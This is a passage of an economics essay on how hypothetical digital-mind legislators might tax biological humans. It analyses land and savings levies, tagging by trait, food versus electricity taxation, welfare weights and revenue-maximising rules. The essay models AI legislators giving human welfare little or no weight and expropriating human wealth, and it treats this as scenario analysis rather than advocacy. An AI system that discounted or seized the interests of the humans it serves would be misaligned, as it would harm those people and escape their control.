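In the invented example used for the land tax, humans own wealth of 100 and digital minds own 900. A 50 per cent levy on everyone would raise 500, of which digital minds would pay 450, and they would also have to worry about future levies. As long as the law has to treat all savers alike, digital minds' concern for their own savings also protects human savings.

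A levy on humans alone would raise 50, and the loss of human saving might barely affect the economy. Suppose humans provide 2 of every 100 units of new capital. If they stopped saving altogether, investment would fall by at most 2 per cent, and digital savers would probably fill part of the gap. In Judd's model, workers who tax capitalists eventually hurt themselves, because capitalists do all the saving. Digital legislators who taxed humans would not hurt themselves in this way, because humans would do so little of the saving.

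A levy on humans could also make digital savers fear one on themselves. Suppose that each percentage point of perceived yearly risk of a 50 per cent levy raises the return they require by about half a point and reduces their capital by 5 per cent, or 45. If the levy on humans permanently adds one point to the perceived risk, some projects that would have earned between 5 and 5.5 per cent no longer go ahead. These projects would have earned on average a quarter of a point more than the 5 per cent savers used to require, so the loss on 45 of capital is about 0.11 a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that loss has a present value of about 2, far less than the 50 taken from humans.

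If the levy adds ten points to the perceived risk, digital capital halves. The lost projects would have earned an average of 2.5 points more than savers required before the levy, so the loss is about 11 a year, or a present value of about 225. This is a hundred times the loss from one point of added risk, because the loss, like the excess burden of a tax, grows with the square of the increase. The levy breaks even at a little under five points of added risk. This calculation gives no weight to what humans lose and leaves out any fall in other tax revenue, which would make the levy less attractive.

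How much the levy worried digital savers would depend on the legislature's stated reason for it. If the legislature said it was taxing biological humans because they were biological, few digital minds would expect to be next. A levy on people who had stopped being productive would be more worrying, because newer minds might one day make today's digital workers obsolete too. Digital owners might also have agreed to respect human property as part of respecting each other's. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that transfers to the rest of the population would be insecure if they depended only on wealthy owners continuing to cooperate with one another, since a shock could disrupt that cooperation.

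Kydland and Prescott also suggested a delay before new policies take effect. A year's notice of a levy would help those who could leave or hide their wealth within that time, and digital minds could probably do either. It would do little for a human who was unwilling to emigrate and whose wealth was already on record.

Humans who saw a levy coming could reduce what the state takes by spending their savings first. But someone who expects to live off her savings for another forty years can't spend much of them early. If she has 1,000,000 earning 5 per cent, she can live on 50,000 a year indefinitely. A 50 per cent levy cuts that to 25,000. The remaining 500,000 is as inelastic as the original million, so the argument for the first levy also justifies a second, which would leave her with 12,500 a year.

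## Taxing humans as a group or through the goods they buy

Taxes on land and savings reach humans through what they own. A legislature could instead tax people for being biological. Humans can escape a tax on human owners of an asset by selling it, but they could escape a tax on being biological only by uploading. A fixed charge on each human would therefore come close to a lump-sum tax.

### Tagging

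Economists call it "tagging" when a government bases a person's tax on a visible trait that is hard to change. The term comes from *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (Akerlof, 1978), which compares separate benefits for particular groups with a single scheme for everyone. Suppose 10 people in a town of 100 cannot work and the other 90 earn 50,000 a year each. Paying everyone 10,000 a year would cost a million, which requires a tax of about 22 per cent on earnings. If officials can identify the 10 who cannot work, perhaps by their age, they can pay only those people, which costs 100,000 and requires a tax of about 2 per cent.

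Akerlof uses tags to identify people who need help. In the imagined society most humans earn little, so being biological would be a fairly good sign of need, and a legislature that followed Akerlof would pay humans extra. Legislators who want a surcharge on humans have to treat the tag instead as a sign that a person will not respond to tax.

### The proposal to tax men more than women

The closest thing to a worked-out plan of that kind would tax men and women at different rates. Studies have long found that women's hours of paid work respond more to pay than men's do. Alesina, Ichino and Karabarbounis argue in *Gender Based Taxation and the Division of Family Chores* (2009; final version 2011) that a government should therefore tax women's earnings at a lower rate.

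In their basic model, a husband and wife each decide how much to work and how much to train, and more training brings a higher wage. The government has to raise a fixed sum and gives both spouses equal weight. If σ is the elasticity of a person's hours with respect to the wage, the elasticity of their taxable earnings with respect to the share they keep after tax works out as

e = (1 + 3σ)/(1 − σ)

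Earnings respond more than hours because a tax also discourages training, which lowers the wage, and the lower wage discourages work again. The best tax rates t then make

e × t/(1 − t)

the same for both spouses, which is the inverse-elasticity rule in a form that allows for large taxes. The table gives the results when the government needs 15 per cent of national income. The gains are relative to a single rate for everyone.

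| Elasticity of men's hours | Elasticity of women's hours | Men's tax rate divided by women's | Gain in output | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.29 | 1.21 | 0.56% | 0.22% |
| 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.18% | 0.48% |
| 0.19 | 0.37 | 1.62 | 4.29% | 1.81% |

In the middle row, men would pay about 17 per cent and women about 13 per cent. The gains are large for such a small difference in rates, and they depend heavily on the assumption about training. Under that assumption, elasticities for hours of 0.21 for men and 0.31 for women become about 2.1 and 2.8 for earnings. If people really responded that strongly, revenue would peak at a tax rate of about 33 per cent for men and 26 per cent for women, and many governments would raise more revenue by taxing work less.

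Alesina and colleagues then explain why the elasticities differ. In a fuller version of the model, couples bargain over chores. A spouse with few chores can commit to a career and works partly for promotion and interest, so a change in pay affects that spouse's hours less. A spouse with many chores works mainly for the wage. If men bargain from a stronger position, women do more of the chores and have a higher elasticity. A lower tax on women gives the couple a reason to share the chores more evenly, which brings the elasticities closer together. The difference the tax relies on therefore depends partly on how couples divide chores. In the data that Alesina and colleagues cite, married American women were still about four times as responsive as men, but the ratio had fallen over several decades.

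When a couple pools its income, taxing him more and her less can leave both better off if it reduces excess burden. Humans and digital minds would not usually pool their income, so humans might not share the gain from a higher tax on them.

### How well a tag measures responsiveness

Bahn, Bredemeier and Juessen (2025) tested the idea on American survey data in *Household chores, taxes, and the labor-supply elasticities of women and men*. They explain the difference between men and women more simply. Suppose two people each work 50 hours a week, including housework, but one does 40 of those hours for pay and the other 25. If a pay rise leads each to do one more paid hour, paid work rises by 2.5 per cent for the first and 4 per cent for the second, although their attitudes to work are identical.

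Bahn and colleagues found that the division of chores had a substantial effect on elasticities, while gender itself mattered less. Because officials cannot observe how couples divide chores, the researchers calculated how close simpler tax rules would come to the ideal rates within each couple. Taxing by gender captured 40 to 50 per cent of the possible efficiency gain, but required marginal rates 25 to 35 percentage points higher for men than for women. Taxing spouses separately captured over 50 per cent under a schedule as progressive as the present American one, and up to 60 per cent under a somewhat more progressive one. Taxes based on height and body mass did worse than both gender-based and separate taxation.

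A gender tax would overcharge a man who does most of the housework. A surcharge on humans would make similar mistakes. It would fall on a human whose business could easily move abroad and miss a digital lawyer whose wage is mostly rent because the law limits the number of copies. Bahn and colleagues' percentages apply only to American couples, but digital legislators can run the same test. Before they tag anyone, they should check whether income, rent or assets predict responses to taxes better than biology does.

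Other critics have found effects that the elasticity argument leaves out. Bahn and colleagues cite work by Hundsdoerfer and Matthaei on whether people work less when they think a gender tax is unfair. If they do, the tax itself raises the elasticity of the group it targets. Bahn and colleagues also cite Meier and Rainer, who point out that when spouses do not fully cooperate, each ignores how much their own earnings benefit the other. The main earner provides the larger benefit, which is a reason to tax that person less.

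According to Alesina and colleagues, the proposal to tax women less than men had never been "on the table" as policy, though economists had made the theoretical case since the 1970s. Some economists did support it, and Hanson asks in his blog post *Gender Tax* how many would have done so if the same careful analysis had favoured taxing men less than women. Digital legislators persuaded by the inverse-elasticity rule would have reason to ask whether they would still find it persuasive if it favoured humans.

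### The height tax

A tag can also raise someone's tax without any difference in elasticity. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) uses data on 1,738 white American men in their thirties. Those over 72 inches tall earned an average of $17.28 an hour, about 16 per cent more than the $14.84 average for those under 70 inches. The paper assumes that height does not affect how people feel about work or money.

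The government in the model is utilitarian, meaning that it wants to maximize everyone's total satisfaction. It would like to take more from people with greater earning ability, but it sees only income, and able people can reduce an income tax by working less. They can't reduce a tax on height that way. Tall people earn more on average, so the government can transfer money from them as a group to short people and rely less on taxes that discourage work. On Mankiw and Weinzierl's figures, a tall man earning $50,000 should pay $4,500 more in tax than a short man earning the same, a difference of 9 per cent of his income.

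Mankiw and Weinzierl expect many readers to find a height tax absurd, and they ask them to work out why. The tax follows from the well-documented link between height and wages and from the standard theory of income taxation. Readers who accept the theory should therefore accept the tax and look for other traits that predict wages, unless they conclude that the theory misses something people believe about justice.

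In a society of humans and digital minds, the reasoning behind the height tax would favor taxing digital minds, while the inverse-elasticity rule would favor taxing humans. Digital minds correspond to the tall men in the data because they earn more. In one version of the model, the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to how much that person already consumes, and the best policy makes average consumption equal across height groups. If legislators gave humans and digital minds equal weight and both got the same satisfaction from consumption, digital minds would likewise pay humans until the two groups' average consumption was equal, or until the humans' own property had made up the difference.

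The gender tax avoids this conflict because men tend to earn more and respond less to taxes, so both arguments support taxing them more. Humans who earn little and respond little would pay more under one argument and receive money under the other. Rejecting all tags would protect them from the surcharge but also remove this argument for paying them.

### Equal tax for people in equal positions

Many people object to the height tax because two men with the same income would owe different amounts. They appeal to horizontal equity, the principle that people in equal positions should pay equal tax. Akerlof lists similar treatment of similar incomes among the advantages of a scheme without tags. A utilitarian government has no independent reason to respect the principle, because it considers only total welfare.

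Horizontal equity would forbid a tax on being biological if "position" means income and wealth, since a human and a digital mind who each had 50,000 would owe different amounts. Digital legislators might reply that the two are not in equal positions, because a human has to eat, sleeps a third of the time and will grow old. But these differences make 50,000 worth less to her, so they are reasons to tax her less. The inverse-elasticity rule relies instead on the fact that she cannot easily leave or multiply, and having fewer ways to avoid a tax does not make anyone better able to pay it.

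Few governments follow horizontal equity strictly. Mankiw and Weinzierl note that a person's income tax already depends on mortgage interest, gifts to charity, health spending and the number of children. A supporter of the principle can accept some of these as differences in need. The principle would then allow a disability allowance but still rule out the surcharge on humans.

It offers much weaker protection against laws that never mention the group they burden. Alesina and colleagues report that in Germany in 2001, a married woman whose husband earned the average wage lost 50 per cent of her pay to tax if she took a job at two thirds of that wage. A single person with the same job lost 34 per cent. German law taxed couples jointly and did not need to mention women to have this effect. (It also taxed the more responsive group more heavily, which is the opposite of what the inverse-elasticity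 rule recommends.)

### Taxing what only humans need

Taxing food would be an obvious way to tax humans without naming them, because digital minds do not eat. It would work like a tax on humans as a group, but shops would collect it. It would also be hard on poor humans, and Stiglitz disliked Ramsey's high taxes on necessities for the same reason.

Suppose a poor human spends 10,000 a year, including 6,000 on food, and a rich one spends 100,000, including 12,000 on food. The state then taxes food at 50 per cent of its price, and neither eats less. The poor human pays 3,000, or 30 per cent of her former spending, and the rich one pays 6,000, or 6 per cent. Digital minds pay nothing directly. A charge of 4,500 per head would raise the same amount but take more from the poor human. The food tax is therefore less regressive than a poll tax but more regressive than an ordinary tax on spending.

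Economists in rich countries usually advise governments to tax most goods at the same rate, largely because of the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem. Korinek and Lockwood expect the case for equal rates to weaken as labour income shrinks, because it assumes a government that redistributes mainly by taxing earnings and worries mainly about discouraging work. With few earnings left to tax, problems such as evasion, untaxable goods and home production become more important. Taxing different goods at different rates might then be worth the trouble, and they think Ramsey's principles could become influential again.

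Home production matters a good deal for a food tax because people without jobs have time to garden. If a shop sells vegetables for 1.00 before tax and 1.50 after it, someone who can grow them at a cost of 1.30 in seeds, tools and effort will do so. The state collects no tax on them, and each unit wastes 0.30 because the shop could have supplied it for 1.00. Humans need food, but some could replace taxed food with their own, so the tax base for a good can be far more elastic than the need for it.

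A revival of Ramsey's principles would not by itself single out humans. A digital mind needs electricity and hardware as much as a human needs food, so a legislature that taxed necessities should also consider taxing those. Whether it did might depend on what the law counted as consumption.

### Why economists advise against taxing inputs

Suppose a bakery can make a loaf with an electric oven for 10 or with a gas oven for 12. A tax of 3 on the electricity used for each loaf raises the cost of the electric loaf to 13, so the bakery switches to gas. The state collects nothing, and each loaf uses 2 more in resources than necessary. If the state puts the tax of 3 on the bread instead, the bakery keeps its electric oven, the buyer pays 13, and the state collects 3.

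Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this. Their production efficiency theorem holds that under the best set of taxes, the economy could not make more of one good without making less of another. The government should therefore tax what people consume and not what businesses buy from each other. A tax on inputs changes the prices consumers pay, but the government can produce the same prices by taxing final goods directly. If the tax on inputs also wastes resources, the government can remove it and adjust the taxes on final goods so that consumer prices stay the same while the economy produces more. It can then use the surplus to make people better off.

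The proof assumes that the government can tax every final good at any rate and that no owner keeps untaxed pure profits. Stiglitz and Dasgupta showed that when these conditions fail, a tax on inputs may be worth the inefficiency it causes. In many poor countries, for example, the state cannot observe what farmers sell to their neighbours, but it can tax fertiliser or imported tractors.

The distinction between inputs and consumption appears in proposals for taxing AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, suggest a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that providers charge for. They would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A person who asked an AI for advice about her garden would pay the tax, while a company that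 used the same model to do its accounts would not.

### Food as consumption and electricity as an input

In a society of humans and digital minds, the same distinction could shift much of the tax onto humans even if the law never mentioned biology. In an invented example, humans spend 100 a year, including 60 on basic food and shelter. Digital minds spend 900, including 600 on the electricity and hardware that keep them running. The state needs to raise 68 from a tax on spending.

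| What the law exempts | Tax rate | Humans pay | Digital minds pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs of digital minds, as inputs | 17% | 17 | 51 |
| Nothing | 6.8% | 6.8 | 61.2 |
| Running costs of digital minds, and basic food and shelter | 20% | 8 | 60 |

Exempting only the running costs makes humans pay two and a half times as much as they would if the law taxed all spending. The difference would be greater if, as Hanson expects, competition left digital workers with little income beyond their running costs. If digital minds spent 870 on running costs and 30 on everything else, humans would pay about 52 of the 68.

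The best defence of the exemption is that taxing the electricity might not help humans much. When digital wages barely cover running costs, buyers end up paying a tax on those costs, as they did with the digital lawyers. Humans in the example buy 100 of the 400 in final goods, so they would bear about a quarter of the tax, the same 17 as before. Businesses would also waste resources trying to use less electricity. Taxing running costs shifts the burden from humans only to the extent that digital minds earn more than those costs.

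This defence works for electricity that is an input to production. Hanson's workers who run for one eight-hour shift and then end use power only because someone wants the work done. But a digital mind that finishes work and spends the evening composing music uses electricity for itself, and an exemption for everything that keeps a mind running would cover that electricity too. To exempt only the work, officials would have to determine what the electricity was used for, and the owner of both the mind and the machine would always prefer to call it work.

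One could also call a human gardener's lunch an input to the garden, since she could not dig without eating. Tax authorities usually don't count the lunch as a business cost, because she would have eaten anyway, and allow only spending caused by the job, such as a spade. That rule is reasonable, but it implies that a digital mind that would keep running without a job should also pay tax on its electricity. And if a human's wage only just covered her food, as Malthus feared, a tax on food would have to raise wages or reduce the number of workers, just as a tax on electricity does for digital minds. Under this rule, the tax treatment depends on whether someone would exist and consume without the job, which can differ between two digital minds as easily as between a human and a digital mind.

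Stiglitz's argument about taxing petrol also applies to both humans and digital minds. A driver uses petrol to produce travel for herself. In principle, the state should tax the travel rather than the petrol, but it cannot observe how much she drives, so it taxes the petrol instead. Similarly, a human uses food to produce a life, and a digital mind uses electricity. The state cannot tax the activity of living directly in either case, so the argument gives it as much cause to tax the electricity as the food.

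Digital minds might also enjoy themselves without buying anything that a tax on final goods could reach, for example by thinking about mathematics on hardware they own. For a similar reason, Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use of AI services only while humans are still the main consumers. Later in their model, they think taxes on compute and other AI capital become appropriate. An exemption for computing that makes sense in a human economy may therefore be inefficient in a digital one, even for legislators who care only about revenue.

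The theorem also depends on an assumption about who the consumers are. Diamond and Mirrlees divide the economy into firms, which produce, and households, whose satisfaction is the purpose of production. If digital minds are equipment, their electricity is an input to firms, and a tax on it is a tax on production. If they are people whose satisfaction counts, what they spend to stay alive is household consumption, like humans' spending on food. Digital legislators who claimed the exemption for themselves would be classifying their own living expenses as production inputs while still counting their own satisfaction among the goals of the tax system.

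## How much the welfare of human taxpayers counts

Digital legislators who count their own satisfaction when they set taxes must also decide how much human satisfaction counts. The inverse-elasticity rule does not address this. Coady and Dreze (2000) point out in *Commodity taxation and social welfare* that taxes on goods redistribute between people and affect how the economy uses its resources, as well as raising revenue.

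### The rule for people who differ

Diamond (1975), in *A many-person Ramsey tax rule*, extended Ramsey's result to a society whose members differ. Purchases no longer fall equally for every good, but fall further for goods bought mainly by people with low welfare weights:

proportional fall in quantity = 1 − average weight of the good's buyers

The average counts each buyer in proportion to how much of the good she buys. The fall is again a compensated one. A person's weight includes both the value legislators put on an extra dollar of income for her and the tax she would pay when she spent it. If she would pay 10 cents in tax, her weight is 0.1 higher because the state gets that much back.

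In the two-base example, purchases of both goods fell by 4 per cent, which corresponds to a weight of 0.96 for everyone. The legislature might instead give humans a weight of 0.98 and digital minds 0.94. If humans buy three quarters of a good, its buyers have an average weight of 0.97, and purchases should fall by 3 per cent. If humans buy a quarter of it, purchases should fall by 5 per cent. Elasticities still determine the tax needed to produce a given fall, but how far purchases should fall now depends on who buys the good. Murty (2018), in *Some principles for corrective taxation of externalities in a second-best world*, gives much the same description of the rule, with tax rates that depend on how consumption of each good is divided among consumers and on how society values those consumers' welfare.

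### A tax rate for each weight

The rule becomes simpler when each group has a separate tax base. Let g be the group's welfare weight, e the elasticity of its tax base with respect to the share it keeps after tax, and τ the tax as a share of the base. If the legislature raises the tax slightly, each extra dollar it would collect from an unchanged base costs the taxpayers a dollar, which the legislature values at g. The base also shrinks, which loses e × τ/(1 − τ) of revenue. At the best rate, the gain equals the loss:

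1 − g = e × τ/(1 − τ)

Solving for the rate gives

τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + e)

| Welfare weight (g) | Tax rate if e = 0.25 | Tax rate if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Low elasticity leads to heavy taxation only when the weight on taxpayers' welfare is below one. At a weight of one, a dollar is worth as much to the taxpayer as to the public, so taxing it away brings no net gain, and any response to the tax is a loss. Above one, the formula gives a subsidy, which is larger when elasticity is low. At a weight of 1.1, the subsidy is 67 per cent of the base if the elasticity is 0.25, and 11 per cent if it is 1.

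At low tax rates, a small difference in weights can cancel out a large difference in elasticity. With elasticities of 0.25 for humans and 1 for digital minds, the formula gives a tax rate of 10 per cent for both if the weights are 0.97 for humans and 0.89 for digital minds. The human weight is only about 9 per cent higher, although the elasticities differ fourfold. For both groups to pay 40 per cent, the human weight would have to be two and a half times the digital one. Elasticity therefore matters more when the state needs a lot of revenue.

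If the state can also pay everyone the same sum, it should adjust that payment until the average weight in the population is one. Paying each person a dollar costs a dollar per person, so if the average weight were above one, a larger payment would be worth its cost. In a population that is nine tenths digital, the average is mostly the weight of digital minds. If the legislature values an extra dollar for a human at four fifths of an extra dollar for a digital mind, the weights are about 0.82 for humans and 1.02 for digital minds. At an elasticity of 0.25, the human tax rate is then about 42 per cent.

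### Rich humans beside poor digital minds

Legislators with no prejudice against humans might still give human welfare a low weight because humans are rich. If copying drives digital wages down to subsistence, a human who owns a house and some savings could be wealthy by comparison. If everyone gets the same satisfaction from a given income, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before, taking a dollar from a rich person does less harm than taking it from a poor one. Stiglitz (1987), in *Pareto Efficient and Optimal Taxation and the New New Welfare Economics*, traces this egalitarian argument to the nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth.

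In his later essay on Ramsey, Stiglitz reports a broad consensus among optimal tax economists that the social value of an extra dollar falls by 1 to 2 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. If a human has $30,000 a year and a digital mind has $10,000, an extra dollar is therefore worth between a ninth and a third as much to the human as to the digital mind. If the state pays its revenue to digital minds, the human's welfare weight before any tax is in that range.

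With these weights held fixed and an elasticity of 0.25, the formula gives tax rates of 73 to 78 per cent. But at those rates the taxpayer would be poorer than the digital minds who received her money. If the legislature takes into account that her weight rises as she gets poorer, the best rate is about 48 to 53 per cent, which leaves her with 12,000 or 13,000 a year. That is still a heavy tax, and a higher elasticity would reduce it.

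The consensus is based partly on how people behave when they face risks. Stiglitz warns that there is no such easy method for comparing people whose preferences differ, and a human and a digital mind might differ far more than any two humans do.

Paying tax revenue to digital minds might not make them any richer. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that if digital minds multiply until their wages fall to subsistence, their claims on public payments become effectively insatiable. Each payment could lead to more minds at the same low income, so a human taxpayer would still look rich by comparison however much she paid. A legislature could stop this and raise digital minds' wages by limiting copying, which would also weaken the egalitarian case for taxing her.

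Edgeworth's reasoning doesn't support a tax on humans as such. A digital landowner with 30,000 a year would have the same low weight as a human one, and a penniless human would have a high weight.

### Cheap lives and many lives

Digital minds might have a stronger claim to resources than humans, even if humans were no richer. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. In one of their hypothetical cases, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life.

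If legislators value a month of human life and a month of digital life equally, and spend the revenue on running more digital minds, the human welfare weight is 1/120, or about 0.008. At an elasticity of 0.25, the best tax rate on humans is then 79.9 per cent, compared with 80 per cent at a weight of zero. Legislators who care equally about every life could therefore set almost the same tax as legislators who give human welfare no weight.

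However, this depends on spending the money to run more minds. Suppose the population is fixed and a digital mind can meet the same needs as a human at a tenth of the cost. If the value of an extra dollar falls by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, a government that maximises total satisfaction gives both the same budget. If the value falls by 2 per cent, the digital mind gets about a third as much as the human, because it is already so well off. Within the range that Stiglitz reports, lower living costs alone give the state no reason to move money from humans to digital minds.

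*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related criticism. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but their first reason for expecting such beings is that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans. Many minds can together outweigh humanity even if none of them has a stronger claim than a human.

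Whether the larger number matters depends partly on whether creating a happy new mind is as good as helping someone who already exists. On the strict view that people have duties only to those who exist, nobody has a moral reason to create the extra minds. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject this view, since it also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for future generations.

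Even on the strict view, digital minds have some strong claims. Money could let an existing mind run faster and experience several years in one calendar year. It could also pay to keep running an obsolete mind that its owner would otherwise delete. These gains might be large, but they would go to particular minds, so the state could not keep increasing the total benefit simply by making copies.

Simple utilitarianism implies that humans should give everything to super-beneficiaries and perish once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because a digital economy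 could be astronomically rich.

That split could come about without a tax. In the earlier example, humans own 100 of a total wealth of 1,000. To cut their share to 0.01 per cent immediately, the state would have to take 99.9 of their 100. If it took nothing, and human wealth stayed at 100 while digital wealth grew until the total was 1,000,000, the human share would fall to the same level. With digital wealth doubling every month, as Hanson thought possible, that would take about ten months. At 4 per cent growth a year, it would take nearly 180 years.

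Humans in the example own two fifths of the land, and growth would not reduce that share, even if digital savings multiplied a thousandfold. A utilitarian legislature that could wait for savings to become unimportant might therefore still want to tax land.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a possibility they regard as more controversial, that some minds have higher moral status than humans, so that their interests would count for more even when they were no stronger. They cite a principle of non-discrimination under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle would forbid digital legislators to ignore human welfare merely because humans are biological, but they could still give a rich human's extra dollar a low weight.

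### Poor humans and expensive needs

The egalitarian argument favours humans if they are the poorer group. Humans without land or savings might earn almost nothing, while digital minds with scarce skills earned high wages. If the state spent its revenue on other things, the weight on a poor human's income could exceed one, and under the formula the state should pay her.

In Stiglitz's 1987 survey, people differ only in productivity. The government knows each person's ability and can charge lump-sum taxes, and satisfaction from goods does not depend on how much someone works. A utilitarian government then gives everyone the same consumption but has more productive people work more, which leaves them worse off than the others. Stiglitz compares this with the Marxist maxim about taking from each according to ability. Applying the model to humans and digital minds gives both groups equal consumption,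 as the reasoning behind the height tax does, with digital minds doing most of the work. A government that cared only about the worst-off person would aim for equal satisfaction instead, which would be less harsh on productive digital minds.

An extra dollar can be worth more to a human than to a digital mind with a lower income, because the human may have higher living costs. Suppose a human has $12,000 a year but needs $10,000 for food and shelter, while a digital mind has $6,000 and needs $1,000 for electricity and hardware. The human has $2,000 to spare and the digital mind has $5,000. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spare income, it is worth two and a half times as much to the human.

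Shulman and Bostrom draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that humans are expensive to keep alive. If the state pays every mind the same basic income, a growing digital population can push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If the state spends its money where it buys the most benefit, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Legislators would give human taxpayers' welfare more weight if they considered how badly off a tax would leave them, and less if they considered how much life the money could buy for others.

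As a precedent for the more generous approach, they mention that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities whose support is expensive, including elderly and disabled people. Supporting humans in this way would be easier to afford if they became a very small group.

Economic efficiency can't decide between these approaches. A tax system is Pareto efficient if the state cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In his 1987 model, Stiglitz finds many efficient systems, including some in which the less able would pay higher lump-sum taxes than the more able if such taxes were possible. A utilitarian government would not choose those systems if everyone got the same satisfaction from goods and leisure, with the two independent of each other. A digital legislature could therefore tax unproductive humans to enrich productive digital minds and still have a Pareto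 efficient tax system.

### Why a zero weight can lead to a low tax

The model by Korinek and Lockwood, in which an AI entity owns all the capital, combines a zero weight with a tax of about 4 per cent a year. The AI uses part of each year's output for its own goals, which the state cannot tax. The government takes a share τ of the rest for humans to consume, and what remains is next year's capital. If K is capital at the start of a year and G is the factor by which it would grow without tax, then

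human consumption = τ × G × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × K

Humans value consumption by its logarithm, so an increase of 1 per cent adds the same satisfaction however rich they are. They discount each later year by a factor β, commonly about 0.96. Leaving out terms that the tax does not affect, their total satisfaction is

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking a larger share each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is highest when τ = 1 − β, or 4 per cent.

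Suppose capital starts at 100, would grow by 20 per cent a year without tax, and is taxed at the end of each year. A 4 per cent tax raises 4.8 in the first year, while a 50 per cent tax raises 60. But the lighter tax lets capital grow by about 15 per cent a year, while the heavier one shrinks it by 40 per cent a year. From the fifth year on, the lighter tax raises more each year. By the thirteenth, it has raised more in total than the heavier tax could ever raise.

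The low rate depends on how readily humans shift consumption between years. In another case that Korinek and Lockwood consider, humans are less willing to wait for later consumption. They take more now because their descendants will be much richer, and the best rate with the same growth is about 11 per cent. If capital doubled every month, the same formula would give a yearly tax of more than 98 per cent, and capital would still grow about sixtyfold a year.

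Korinek and Lockwood offer more than one reason to give the AI entity no weight. It may pursue goals that don't benefit humans, or its human owners may be so rich that further consumption adds almost nothing to their welfare. The second reason would not apply to a human who lives on modest savings.

### Exchanging the roles

Korinek and Lockwood's model can also be applied to a case they do not consider, in which humans own the taxed capital and digital legislators give human losses no weight. If nothing else changes, the best tax is again 1 − β, where β is now the digital legislators' discount factor. Legislators who discount by 4 per cent per calendar year would take 4 per cent. If they thought a thousand times faster and discounted by 4 per cent for each year they experienced, revenue a calendar year away would be worth almost nothing to them, so they would take nearly everything at once.

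Patient legislators might do the same. In the original model, humans live entirely on the tax, so they have to leave something for later years. Digital legislators can live on the rest of the economy, so they would leave capital with humans only if it would grow faster there than elsewhere.

Suppose humans earn 5 per cent a year on their savings and spend three fifths of that return, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. Digital investors earn the same 5 per cent and reinvest it all. Over ten years, savings of 100 would grow to 122 if humans held them and to 163 if digital investors did. Legislators who cared only about future revenue from this wealth, and could ignore how a levy would affect later saving, would take it immediately and invest it themselves.

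Korinek and Lockwood's argument for restraint does not apply to land, because the share of rent the state takes this year does not affect a plot's rent next year. The rent might rise as the digital economy grows, but that would not depend on how much the owner kept.

### A government that wants only revenue

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked what constitution citizens should want if their government tries to raise as much revenue as it can. The first row of the rate table describes such a government, which gives taxpayers' welfare a weight of zero. Its best rate is 1/(1 + e), and any higher rate would reduce revenue.

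A government that values its taxpayers stops raising taxes when the extra revenue is no longer worth what they lose. A revenue-maximising government keeps raising them even after it has paid for the courts and the power grid. Digital legislators might maximise revenue from humans only, and use the surplus to pay digital taxpayers or lower their taxes.

Under such a government, people who can respond to a tax end up with more. If humans' tax base would be worth 100 without a tax, then at an elasticity of 0.25 the state charges 80 per cent, the base shrinks to 67, and humans keep 13 after tax. At an elasticity of 1, the state charges 50 per cent, the base shrinks to 50, and they keep 25. Humans may lose some enjoyment by changing what they do, but they are still better off than if they had been unable to respond.

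Brennan and Buchanan concluded that citizens who distrust their government might want narrow tax bases that are easy to avoid. Most tax economists advise broad bases, because avoidance is wasteful. Humans might welcome rules that made every tax harder to avoid if the legislature gave human and digital losses equal weight, but if it gave human losses no weight, untaxed goods such as home-grown vegetables would help protect them.

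### Paying for what the state provides

Benefit-based taxation sets taxes according to what taxpayers receive from the state. It doesn't use elasticities or welfare weights, so the tax doesn't depend on how much an extra dollar is worth to the taxpayer. Adam Smith thought people should contribute in proportion to the income they enjoy under the state's protection.

If income is proportional to wealth, humans who own 100 of a total wealth of 1,000 would pay a tenth of the cost of government, or 2 if services cost 20. The state could not use their immobility, or the greater satisfaction digital minds would get from the money, as a reason to charge them more. But it would have no reason to support a human who owned nothing, since taxes would pay only for services that benefited the taxpayers.

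The standard gives a different answer if officials measure benefits by what each group would lose without the state. Suppose that without courts, other people would seize 90 of the humans' 100 and 90 of the digital minds' 900. The two groups benefit equally, so each would owe 10, which is 10 per cent of human wealth and about 1 per cent of digital wealth. A human who would lose everything without protection might owe a very large sum, which would be hard to distinguish from extortion. Charging for electricity by use would be simpler and would fall mainly on data centres.

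In his comment on Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Weinzierl argues that taxes help make a political and economic system legitimate, a deeper purpose that most optimal tax theory leaves out. He thinks this may explain why governments commonly tax capital even though standard theory implies they shouldn't. A tax on capital discourages investment, but it may still be worthwhile if it makes people more willing to accept the system.

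Digital legislators might limit taxes on humans if they wanted humans to accept the law as legitimate. The usual calculation omits the risk that humans who lost most of their land or savings to a tax with no excess burden would stop accepting the law. But digital workers at subsistence might object to a system in which human landowners paid only for courts and power lines. Weinzierl's argument concerned AI owners who had become enormously rich while humans still controlled the AI. In a digital society, it could support a heavier tax on humans if most digital minds saw humans as the privileged owners.

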